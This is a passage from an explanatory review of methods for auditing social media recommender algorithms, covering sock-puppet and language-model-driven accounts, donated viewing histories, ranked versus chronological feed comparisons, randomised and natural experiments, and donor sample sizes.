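Even if a platform registers everything an automated account does, the account may make choices that few people would. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) examined a conflict between two kinds of evidence about YouTube. Automated accounts that followed its recommendations found increasingly extreme videos, but records of real people's browsing suggested that recommendations were not the main route to such videos, which people often reached from other websites.

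The researchers built a simulation to show how both findings could be true. It has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. The two extreme topics have 75 items each and appeal to few users. Each item has a fixed "utility" for each user, which is how much that user values it.

The simulated recommender uses collaborative filtering, which suggests items that similar users have chosen. For user *i*, it finds the ten users with the most similar histories and gives item *j* this score:

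score(*i*, *j*) = Σ cos(*i*, *k*) · *s*(*k*, *j*) / Σ cos(*i*, *k*)

Here *k* runs over the ten similar users, cos(*i*, *k*) measures how similar user *k*'s history is to user *i*'s, and *s*(*k*, *j*) is 1 if user *k* has chosen item *j* and 0 if not. Suppose there are only three similar users, with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first two have chosen the item. Its score is (0.8 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6), or 0.7.

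At each step, the system offers 20 items the user has not yet chosen. In one simulation, users pick among them at random, like a puppet account that follows recommendations blindly. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the system favoured them, but not dramatically.

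In the other simulation, users were more likely to pick items they valued. On average, they chose less extreme content than they would have if they had picked from the whole catalogue with the same preferences, so by the researchers' definition the recommender had "deamplified" extreme content.

A small example shows why the results differ. Suppose three of the 20 recommendations are far-right videos. A puppet that clicks at random picks one of them 15% of the time. A person who values each of those three a tenth as much as each of the others picks one less than 2% of the time (0.3/17.3). Far-right videos then rarely enter that person's history, which gives the system little basis for recommending more.

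Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their simulation an "existence proof". It shows that the two kinds of evidence can be consistent, but not that YouTube works this way. They tested only one set of parameters, and in their model the effect comes from a topic's narrow appeal, so a niche topic such as Japanese carpentry could produce the same effect. The simulated users also have fixed tastes. If seeing extreme videos increased users' taste for them, preference-led users might end up closer to the blind puppets.

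Audits that use automated accounts would be more informative if the accounts made realistic choices. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, for example, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used bots that replay real users' viewing histories.

### Rare paths and vulnerable users

The simulation's result is an average over users, which can hide serious harm to a few. TikTok has more than a billion users, so a path that only one in a thousand followed would still affect over a million people. A donation study could easily miss them, since a random sample of 347 donors would have about a 70% chance of including none of them.

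An automated account that watches every video on one topic may also behave much like some vulnerable users. Someone with a gambling problem, for example, might watch every betting video that appears. Kaplan and colleagues had accounts search for sports betting, watch 25 of the results, and then watch every betting video in their feeds. On average, 89 of the next 200 videos were about betting, compared with three for an account that had shown no interest in it.

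Over the next 200 videos, copies of these accounts rejected betting videos by skipping them or marking them "Not Interested". Some copies later started watching betting videos again, while others kept rejecting them. The team counted a "relapse" if an account that resumed watching received significantly more betting videos than its counterpart that kept rejecting them. This happened in two of five runs after skipping and in one of five after "Not Interested".

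Relapses were more common for cooking, so TikTok wasn't singling out gambling. But the consequences are worse for someone trying to quit gambling, who might watch a few betting videos in a weak moment and find many more the next day. The experiment shows that this can happen, and data donated by people in treatment for gambling could show how often it does.

### Accounts driven by language models

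Older puppets usually follow a script, such as "like any video with one of these hashtags". In several audits published in 2026, researchers had a large language model make part of the decision, hoping the puppets would behave more realistically.

| Audit | Accounts | What the model decides | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pecher and colleagues | 68 on TikTok | Whether a video matches the account's topic and point of view | Compared its labels with their own on 350 videos |
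| Timmers and colleagues | 300 on YouTube | Which recommended video a described person would watch next | Counted how often its choices matched that person's views |
| Morosini and colleagues | 826 on X | Whether a described person would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it | Measured how often accounts acted, without a comparison with people |

The models are clearly better than hashtags at recognising what a video is about. Pecher and colleagues gave their model each video's title, description and speech transcript. It identified the topic correctly in 95% to 98% of cases and the point of view in 90% to 100%. Its accuracy may be lower in a real feed, because the researchers found the test videos by searching for each topic, which may have favoured clear examples.

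Even with correct labels, an automated account doesn't behave like a person. Pecher's automated accounts watched, liked and bookmarked every matching video, and skipped everything else after a second or two. This matters for the audit's main finding. In one group, accounts first watched videos about vaccines, climate change, a flat earth or US politics, then began engaging with cooking videos as well, as a neutral comparison. Cooking eventually dominated the feeds of all but the politics accounts, and the climate change accounts received only six videos on that subject in total.

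The researchers interpret this as TikTok steering users away from topics prone to misinformation. But people interested in vaccines don't usually bookmark every recipe they see, and cooking videos are plentiful. The puppets also used TikTok's website, where Mosnar and colleagues found that likes might not register.

For *TRACE*, Timmers and colleagues ran 100 automated accounts each for a pro-Israel, a pro-Palestinian and a neutral persona. All the accounts watched the same 15 introductory videos and then chose 50 more. Their choices matched the persona's viewpoint 94%, 93% and 65% of the time, respectively. This tests how consistently the accounts followed their personas. A real person who chose videos from one side 94% of the time might be unusually single-minded, and the researchers say they did not intend the experiment to validate user behaviour. Their software can also mix several personas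 in one account, which would better represent people with varied interests.

The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues makes the best use of a language model. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and planned 80 accounts for each. (They planned 1,120 accounts in total, but many failed X's verification.) Accounts with the same persona used the same instructions to choose their actions, even if X saw a different age, location or gender. For a persona π, the effect of changing what X sees from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is:

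Δ = E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π]

*Y* is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its average. Donated data can't provide this comparison, because 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds differ in what they do on X as well as in age.

On average, these changes had little effect. Effects for particular personas varied in direction, and 26 of 252 were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance. The team treats these results as exploratory because each group was small.

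The accounts also read both of X's feeds. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological Following feed, and their share was 39% higher, or about 5.4%, in the algorithmic For You feed. The share of right-leaning posts was 23% higher in the For You feed, but the share of left-leaning posts was not significantly higher. The For You feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these differences reflect which posts are shown as well as their order.

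The agents did not behave like typical people reading a feed. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and followed only 13 authors in more than 243,000 decisions. The model judged each post without memory of earlier ones, so repetition could not reduce a persona's interest in a subject. The instructions also required the model to act on at least one post in five.

Morosini and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need to imitate people faithfully. If the model makes a persona too interested in politics, it does so for both the 25-year-old and the 55-year-old account, and the error drops out when the researchers subtract one result from the other. This holds as long as the extra interest doesn't change how X responds to age. The argument doesn't extend to the amount of toxic content, because the agents' own choices helped shape their feeds, as the researchers acknowledge.

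None of these three audits compared its accounts with records of what people do in a feed, but research on simulated users in other settings shows that such a comparison is possible. In *AlignUSER* (2026), people viewed 5.3 pages per online shopping session, agents trained with the paper's method viewed 5.1, and an earlier simulation called Agent4Rec viewed 4.0. The trained agents' purchase rate was within 2.5 percentage points of people's, while Agent4Rec's differed by 12. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compared simulated users with real interactions and past experiments on food recommendations, but left continuous media feeds for later work. Auditors could also use the simpler test in *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which compares a model's first click on a page with the first clicks of real users.

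There is also some reason to expect a gap between automated accounts and people. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that post popularity and site structure dominated the agents' behaviour. The agents gave a recommender weaker personal signals than people do. Agents with detailed personas might be more distinctive, but they could also be caricatures. In *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed personas that a language model had written for an audit of advertisements and found them consistent and credible, with some stereotyping.

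Language models have made automated accounts better at recognising content, but there is little evidence yet that they make the accounts respond to a feed as people do. Researchers could test this with donated traces by describing a donor to the model from the first half of their history, showing it the videos from the second half, and comparing its choices with the donor's. Even if the choices matched, the simulations would not show how common a behaviour is, because researchers would still choose which people to simulate.

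### Which method suits which question

For a single question, one method usually works better, but many audits need both. They need automated accounts to test whether a factor affects recommendations and donated traces to find out how often it matters.

| Question | Better-suited method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does liking a video change what comes next? | Sock puppets | Researchers can change the like and keep everything else the same |
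| Does a user's declared age affect their feed? | Sock puppets | Accounts with different ages can behave identically |
| Could a 13-year-old's account receive gambling videos? | Sock puppets | No child has to see them |
| Do a platform's controls for unwanted content work? | Sock puppets on the phone app | Copies of one account can try each control |
| How many election videos do people receive? | Donated traces | The answer depends on what real people follow and watch |
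| How does someone's feed change over several months? | Donated exports | The records already exist |
| Which recommendations do people ignore on YouTube's homepage? | Live capture from donors | Exports leave out videos the user didn't click |
| Do people with eating disorders receive more dieting videos? | Donated traces with a survey | Researchers need to know about the donors' health |
| How common is a harmful path that a puppet has found? | Donated traces, with extra recruitment of people at risk | A puppet can show only that the path exists |
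| Has a platform kept its promise to stop recommending something? | Donors for the check, puppets to investigate a failure | Donors cover many real situations, and puppets can isolate the trigger |

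## Separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choices

Suppose Mara donates her TikTok history shortly before an election, and 30 of her last 100 videos support the same party. The same 30 links could appear in her file for three different reasons. TikTok may be promoting that party to everyone. Mara may like the party and watch videos supporting it to the end, which leads TikTok to recommend more of them. Or the party may post so much more than its rivals that almost any way of choosing videos would give her many of its posts.

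These causes also affect one another. TikTok can recommend only videos that someone has made, and Mara may have come to like the party through earlier recommendations. Asking about her politics in a survey would help separate the causes, but not completely, because her answers may already reflect months of using TikTok.

### The missing comparison

To measure the algorithm's effect on Mara, researchers need to know what she would have seen if TikTok had used a different rule to choose her videos. Let *Y*(*r*) be the party's share of her feed under rule *r*. The effect of TikTok's rule *r*₁, compared with an alternative *r*₀, is:

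effect = *Y*(*r*₁) − *Y*(*r*₀)

Mara's history supplies *Y*(*r*₁), which is 30%. Nobody observed *Y*(*r*₀), because she used only one version of TikTok.

The size and direction of the algorithm's effect depend on which feed it is compared with. Suppose the party made up 30% of the videos TikTok showed her, but would have made up 40% of a chronological feed from the accounts she follows and 10% of a random selection of new videos. TikTok's algorithm then lowered the party's share by ten percentage points compared with the chronological feed and raised it by twenty compared with the random one. Anyone who says that an algorithm "amplifies" a party therefore needs to specify the feed used for comparison.

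Platforms could record part of the missing information. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes logs that include items the system could have shown but did not, with the relative probability of each. Because chance partly decides which item a user sees, such logs would contain many small experiments. Researchers could use these experiments to estimate the effect of showing one item instead of another without knowing the users' tastes.

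Data exports contain nothing of this kind, so researchers have to find a stand-in for the feed Mara never saw.

### Replaying a real person's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots that began as copies of a real YouTube user, with the same viewing history. The histories came from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans in a panel run by the market research company Nielsen. The team cut the records into stretches of 120 consecutive videos and selected 125 of these stretches. Only about 1% of all the stretches showed a far-right news diet, so the team oversampled that group, choosing 93 far-right stretches and 32 from people who watched centrist news.

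For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One bot then went on to the next 60 videos the person had really watched. The other three stopped imitating the person and followed fixed rules:

- One always played the top video in the sidebar.
- One picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar.
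- One picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

With repetitions, the experiment produced 1,304 runs of 120 videos each. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel, with positive numbers for the right, and calculated:

preference = score of the person's own videos − score of the rule-following bot's videos

If the person's last 60 videos average 0.15 and the bot's average 0.05, the researchers attribute the 0.10 difference to the person's preference, since YouTube's recommendations alone would have led to the lower score.

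The four bots ended up with similar videos for centrist users, but for far-right users, all three rule-following bots drifted towards less partisan videos. The gap between these three and the fourth bot was larger for people who had watched more far-right content. In the statistical model, each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap, so twenty would add 0.06, or three quarters of the standard deviation of the scores. However, the model explained only 3% to 7% of the variation between videos, and the result for the heaviest far-right viewers came from just 17 histories.

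The researchers classified people by their first 60 videos only. If they had picked people whose whole history was extreme, the bot replaying the last 60 videos would necessarily have looked extreme, and YouTube would have seemed moderate by comparison, whatever it recommended.

In another experiment, bots watched far-right videos and then switched to a centrist person's videos. Far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots that had started with 120 far-right videos than for those that had started with 30.

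The team concluded that YouTube's recommendations played "if anything, a moderating role", at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube automatically pulls far-right viewers further right, but weaker evidence about how they came to watch far-right videos. The panellists made their choices while YouTube's recommender was running, so what the team calls preference includes any suggestions the panellists accepted and any tastes that earlier recommendations had created.

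The bot also plays the next recorded video whatever YouTube recommends, whereas a person might follow a recommendation and go on to watch different videos. The bots replayed months of viewing in two or three days, and they ran in early 2023 on histories recorded up to 15 months earlier. The team doesn't think the faster viewing changed the recommendations much, but could not rule out that it did.

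Researchers could build such bots from donated YouTube exports, though they would have to estimate the viewing times, which the Nielsen records included. They could also replace the recording with a simulated user who reacts to the recommendations. *PersonaAct* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a particular person would like, comment on or share a short video, and how long they would watch it. If the person watched for 20 seconds and the model predicts 15, its score for that video is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Auditors can then reverse the simulated person's tastes and see how readily the feed changes. However, the audit then depends on the model's predictions about situations the real person never encountered.

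### Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one

Researchers can use a platform's second feed, if it has one, as the comparison instead of bots. Twitter let users choose between its ranked feed and one that showed recent posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Comparing the two feeds for the same person removes the effect of differences in whom people follow.

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, recorded volunteers' feeds with a browser extension. They also used Twitter's research API to find out what the accounts that volunteers followed had published. Their main sample was 463 people who used Twitter on a computer in March and early April 2023. For each volunteer, they calculated an amplification ratio:

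*a*(*G*) = (shown_*G* / (published_*G* × *a*_*F*) − 1) × 100%

Here *F* is the set of all tweets from accounts the volunteer follows, and *G* is a group of those tweets, such as the toxic ones. The baseline *a*_*F* is the fraction of *F* that appeared on the volunteer's screen.

Suppose the accounts Mara follows publish 2,000 tweets in two weeks, including 50 toxic ones, and she sees 200 of the 2,000. The baseline is 10%, so a selection made without regard to toxicity would include about five toxic tweets. If she sees eight, the ratio is (8/5 − 1) × 100%, or +60%. Toxic tweets made up 2.5% of what the accounts published and 4% of what she saw.

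In the actual data, about 2.2% of the published tweets were toxic, meaning they contained insults, threats or obscenities. Between mid-January and early February 2023, the ratio for these tweets was +48.7%, or roughly one extra toxic tweet per hundred. For an earlier month, with 101 volunteers, it was +32.0%.

The algorithm's effect on political content varied with the volunteers' own politics. For the 92 volunteers on the left or centre-left, it amplified like-minded accounts by 21% and reduced the visibility of right-leaning ones by 31%. For the 33 on the centre-right, it reduced the visibility of like-minded accounts by 24% and amplified accounts further to the right by 88%. The last estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 168%.

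The ratio compares two weeks of a volunteer's feed with everything the followed accounts published in two weeks, which nobody would read in any feed. Someone who opens a chronological feed in the evening sees mostly that evening's posts. If people post angrier tweets in the evening, the ratio will overstate the algorithm's effect on toxicity, because the chronological feed would also have shown those tweets. Bouchaud and colleagues chose the long period to include the effect of favoring recent tweets, which they regard as one of the platform's design decisions.

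The calculation also leaves out recommended tweets from accounts the volunteers did not follow, which made up about 37% of their feeds. Far-right tweets were 4.2 times as common among these recommendations as among tweets from accounts that far-left volunteers followed. But far-left users presumably follow few far-right accounts, so almost any wider selection would contain more far-right tweets. The study includes neither a neutral baseline nor a ratio for this part of the feed.

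### Asking users which posts they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, avoided the timing problem by collecting both feeds at the same moment. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed and covered the page so the person couldn't read them yet. Meanwhile, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

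The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Reading them also lowered participants' opinion of those opponents.

Comparing the ranked and chronological feeds controls for whom people follow, but not for which tweets they prefer from those accounts. A user who follows a politician might prefer the politician's angriest tweets, for example. Milli and colleagues therefore asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Participants' stated preferences can't explain why the algorithm selected those political tweets.

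The team also made a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. This gives auditors an alternative based on deliberate choice, although people may rate tweets in a survey partly by what they think they ought to want. Because the third feed drew on so few tweets, it also can't show what Twitter would have found by applying the same standard to all available tweets.

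### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

A chronological feed has its own bias because it gives more exposure to people who post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed by dividing each user's attention among followed accounts in proportion to how much they post. If Mara follows only a friend who posts 10 times a week and a campaigner who posts 90 times, the model gives the campaigner 90% of her attention.

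Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter amplified by 162% the accounts that had averaged fewer than 1.4 tweets a week, and reduced by 22% the visibility of those that posted more than ten times a day. An auditor could describe the same amplification ratios as a distortion of users' subscriptions or as a correction for people who post too much.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* reanalysed the tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected. In a sample of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants, Elon Musk's account appeared in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's ranked ones. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility in the ranked feed whatever the participant's politics. The gain disappeared when the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk replied to it or shared its posts.

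Participants still saw more of the right-leaning accounts, so this result does not show that the algorithm had no political effect. The controls suggest this happened because the system rewarded anger and Musk's attention, rather than right-wing opinions themselves. The researchers describe their work as an account of what users experienced, not as a strict test of cause.

A deeper problem is that the algorithm also shapes the chronological feed. People follow accounts they discover in the ranked feed, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological one. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not measure this effect.

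### Switching the feed at random

Random assignment deals with differences in taste by spreading them evenly between groups. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that auditors working without a platform's cooperation should report only "bounded, correlational conclusions", because they cannot assign users to different treatments. That is sound advice for a study that uses only view counts or donated histories, but researchers can sometimes assign treatments without the platform by paying people to change a setting.

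In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users of X through the survey company YouGov and randomly assigned each one to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% the chronological one, so the team could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

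The table gives the difference between people told to switch and similar users told to stay as they were.

| Outcome | Turned the algorithm on | Turned the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
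| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the differences were statistically significant for people who turned the algorithm on, and none were for people who turned it off. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on their hostility towards the other side.

Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in their feed under each setting to their own computer, and then uploaded the file. There were 784 such participants before the experiment and 599 at the end. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts 3% more often, and posts from news organisations 58% less often.

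These records show how the algorithm can change the chronological feed it is compared against. By the end, people who had turned the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological setting throughout, a difference of 9.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). They had started following such accounts and would keep seeing their posts after switching back. The estimate comes from a small group, but it supports the concern that Milli and colleagues raised.

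During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. This may be because the algorithm had already influenced whom those people followed, and turning it off would not have undone that effect. A team that tested only turning the algorithm off could wrongly conclude that it didn't matter.

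The explanation isn't certain, because the researchers did not decide who started with which feed. Random assignment makes comparisons fair within each column of the table, but not between the two columns. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the difference between the columns, but these users may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

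About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. The team compared everyone by assigned feed, including those who hadn't kept to it. Excluding them would have reintroduced self-selection, since people who disliked their new feed were probably more likely to abandon it. As a result, the study somewhat understates what would happen if everyone complied.

### Reordering posts with an extension

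Changing a setting lets researchers test only the feeds that a platform offers, but browser extensions let them test their own rankings. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment on X that moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and hostility between parties up or down in users' algorithmic feeds. Moving the posts affected how users felt about the opposing party.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2026) tested five ranking programs using a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. When a participant opens one of these sites, the extension requests the first 50 to 100 posts or comments and sends their text to the researchers' server. A ranking program there alters the feed and returns it for display. Each program was randomly assigned to one seventh of the participants, and the other two sevenths formed a control group.

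An extension that only reorders posts can't change which posts the platform selected. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), X's For You feed starts from about 1,700 candidate posts. An extension that rearranges the top 100 can't show a post that X ranked 900th or never considered. The experiment therefore tests a new order for X's selection, which may have much less effect than a new selection would. Stray and colleagues partly overcame this by building an extension that can also add posts, but researchers have to find those posts themselves.

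The platform also keeps learning from participants' behavior during the experiment. If an extension moves angry posts to the bottom, participants will probably react to fewer of them, and the platform may then recommend fewer. Part of the measured effect would come from the platform's response to the extension.

Dropout can also bias the comparison between groups. Stray and colleagues had 17,095 installations, but only 9,386 people kept the extension for at least a week. If a calmer ranking bores the angriest participants and they uninstall the extension, those who remain will seem calmer than the control group even if the ranking changed nobody's mood. Researchers can check whether people left each group at similar rates and keep surveying those who uninstalled the extension.

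Random assignment can also isolate the effect of one action, as in Mozilla's test of YouTube's user controls. An extension could give every donor a button for rejecting a video but pass the rejection on to the platform for only half of them. Both groups would reject similar videos, so comparing their later recommendations would show whether the platform had acted on the feedback. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar comparison on TikTok using copied accounts, which gave them tighter control but could not show how much the feature helps people who use it in their own way.

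Experiments on a few thousand people leave the supply of posts almost unchanged. If a platform stopped promoting angry posts in everyone's feed, politicians and influencers might write fewer of them, and even the chronological feed would then contain less anger. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds cannot measure that effect.

### Using changes that the platform makes

When a platform changes its algorithm for everyone on a known date, researchers can compare the periods before and after the change, a method called a natural experiment. Because other things also change over time, researchers need a comparison group that the change should not affect, or should affect less.

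*Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) examines a change that Elon Musk openly made to Twitter's recommender in February 2023. It focuses on Musk's account and uses President Joe Biden's for comparison. To illustrate how such a comparison can work with invented numbers, suppose Musk's posts average 20 million views before the change and 30 million after it, while Biden's rise from 4 million to 5 million. If Musk's views would otherwise have grown by the same 25% as Biden's, they would have reached 25 million, so the change accounts for the other 5 million.

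The calculation fails if the two accounts would have changed differently anyway. Musk might have posted about more popular subjects that month, or news coverage of the change might have sent people to his account. With only one account on each side of the comparison, researchers can't average out such differences.

Milli and colleagues collected their tweets between 11 and 27 February 2023, the same month as Musk's change, so their results, and the prominence of Musk's account in the later reanalysis, may reflect an unusual few weeks.

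The takeover of TikTok's American business early in 2026 by investors led by Oracle's Larry Ellison offered another possible natural experiment. Afterwards, users accused the app of suppressing political videos, and some said their For You feeds contained far less politics. Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover* tested that claim, among others. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reports that the analysis, by eight academics, examined view counts for more than 100,000 public videos. It compared videos about immigration raids, Trump and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with videos about subjects such as recipes and the Oscars.

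Views of the political videos fell almost to zero, but so did views of the videos about recipes and the Oscars. The likely cause was a data centre outage around the time of the takeover. Without the non-political videos for comparison, the researchers could easily have mistaken a technical failure for censorship.

The comparison could test a claim that TikTok had hidden politics from everyone, but not one about subtler changes. The researchers said TikTok could have removed or hidden small numbers of posts without visibly affecting the totals. View counts are also very uneven. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* cites an analysis in which pro-Palestinian videos averaged nearly five times as many views as pro-Israeli ones but had a lower median, so a few very popular videos produced the higher average.

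The takeover is also a poor marker of when the algorithm changed. TikTok said in February that it had not altered the algorithm since the new investors arrived, but Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the researchers, said outsiders could not verify this. The new company planned to retrain the algorithm on Americans' data. If that happened gradually, researchers would have no single date at which to split the data into before and after.

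Donated histories from before and after such a change would let researchers compare each person's feed across the two periods and see whether political videos disappeared for some users but not others. Researchers would still need a comparison group, such as donors in a country where TikTok kept its old owners, and they would have to recruit donors quickly. An American who requested their file in February 2026 would probably have received weeks of viewing history from before the takeover, but a file requested that autumn might not have reached back far enough.

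## How many donors are needed and whom they represent

Donation studies often report millions of views from a few hundred people. Because one person's feed contains many similar videos, those views provide much less information than the same number of independent views would. The number of donors therefore largely determines how precise an estimate can be, and the way researchers recruit donors determines whose feeds the estimate describes.

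### Why millions of views can hold little information

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of TikTok videos is political and has 100 views to examine. Views from 100 randomly chosen people give a rough idea of what users in general see. If all 100 come from one person who dislikes politics, the auditor learns almost nothing about anyone else.

Most studies fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect:

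design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of views per donor, and *ρ* (rho) measures how much more alike one donor's views are than views from different donors. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if each donor sees either only political videos or none. Dividing the total number of views by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent views that would produce an equally precise estimate.

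Zannettou and colleagues collected 9.2 million views from 347 donors, an average of about 26,500 each. With an illustrative *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 26,499 × 0.05, or about 1,326, so the sample provides about as much information as 6,900 independent views.

Longer viewing histories would have barely increased the effective sample size, whereas doubling the number of donors would have doubled it. Keeping only 1,000 views per donor would have discarded 96% of the data but reduced the effective sample size by only 2%, to about 6,800.

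The value of *ρ* depends on the question. If 5% of views are political on average, and individual donors' shares have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, *ρ* is 0.05²/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.05. The 95% margin of error for the average is then about half a percentage point. An analyst who treated all 9.2 million views as independent would report a margin of 0.014 points, which is 36 times too narrow.

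A simpler calculation, which treats each donor's political share as a single observation, gives almost the same answer, a margin of 1.96 × 5/√347, or 0.53 points. Long histories remain useful for studying how one person's feed changes and for finding rare videos, but they can't replace more donors.

The formula for the design effect assumes that everyone contributes equally, which real donors don't. A quarter of Zannettou's donors watched fewer than 41 videos a day, and another quarter watched more than 170. When researchers pool all the views, heavy users count for more. If donor *i* contributes *w*ᵢ views, and donors differ much more from one another than their own views do, the effective number of donors is roughly:

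(Σ*w*ᵢ)² / Σ*w*ᵢ²

Suppose nine donors contribute 1,000 views each and a tenth contributes 11,000. The formula gives 20,000²/130,000,000, or about 3.1, so the ten donors provide about as much information as three.

Unequal contributions can also skew the results towards particular groups. Garimella collected 4.3 million YouTube views from 285 Americans just before the 2024 election. Men contributed considerably more videos on average than women, and Democrats more than Republicans, so a pooled average would give more weight to what male and Democratic donors watched.

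### Choosing a sample size

Researchers can also use the simpler calculation to work out how many donors to recruit. If donors' shares have a standard deviation of 5 points, about 100 donors are enough to estimate the average to within one point, and about 380 to within half a point. Estimating the difference between two groups to within one point takes about 190 donors in each group.

Splitting a sample to compare groups therefore quickly leaves few donors in each group. *Using ‘Ethically Sourced’ Social Media Data to Study Health Marketing Algorithms* (Emery, 2025) describes a pilot study in which about 200 Americans donated Facebook and Instagram data. In an analysis Emery calls "quick and dirty", Black donors were 50% more likely than white donors to receive food advertisements. But if the donors' racial makeup matched the country's, only about 25 were Black, and a few people with unusual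 feeds could have produced much of the difference.

Detecting rare harms requires still larger samples. If a fraction *p* of users has seen a certain kind of video, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen donors has seen it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 347 randomly chosen donors had seen such a video, up to about 0.9% of users might still have seen it. On a platform with 1.3 billion users, that is more than 11 million people. To rule out a problem that affects more than one user in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 donors, none of whom had encountered it.

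All these calculations assume a random sample of users. Donors are volunteers, and most of the people researchers ask do not become donors.

### From invitation to usable file

In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) tracked how many participants dropped out at each step. They surveyed 1,092 German Facebook users and asked whether they would continue with another short task for €2. The 913 who continued then learned that the task was to download two small files from Facebook and share them. Of these, 725 said they were willing, but the researchers could match donated files to only 345 people. Most of those who explained why they had failed reported technical problems with downloading, unpacking or uploading the files. The researchers also received 38 files that they couldn't link to anyone's survey answers, partly because participants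 had to add a code to the file names by hand.

Even this result was probably better than most studies will get, because the participants belonged to a panel of people who regularly answer surveys and had already let researchers install tracking software on at least one of their devices.

*Can We Get Rid of Bias?* (Hase and Haim, 2024) reports larger losses in two German samples, one of students and one from an online panel, who were asked for data from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. NORC's *Online Sports Betting Hits Social Feeds* (2026) reports donations from members of a randomly recruited American panel. Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues, in *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults*, asked a similar Dutch panel for phone data on exercise. The percentages in the table are shares of the people each team asked.

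| Study | People asked | Said they were willing | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keusch and colleagues, German Facebook users | 913 | 79% | 38% |
| Hase and Haim, students | 345 | 63% | 20% |
| Hase and Haim, online panel | 2,039 | 52% | 12% |
| NORC, American panel | 2,557 | 32% | 14% |
| Keusch and colleagues, Dutch smartphone owners aged 50 and over | 1,889 | 32% | 14% |

About a quarter to a half of the people who said they would donate did so, so a team that plans its sample from stated willingness will end up with far too few donors. Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues (2025) write in *Can't get enough data?* that the donation rate is usually no more than 25% when researchers ask at the end of a survey.

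### Who donates

A low donation rate does not by itself make a sample misleading. If donors were like everyone else, researchers would only need to invite more people. Hase and Haim tested whether donors differed by comparing their donors with everyone who had answered their survey.

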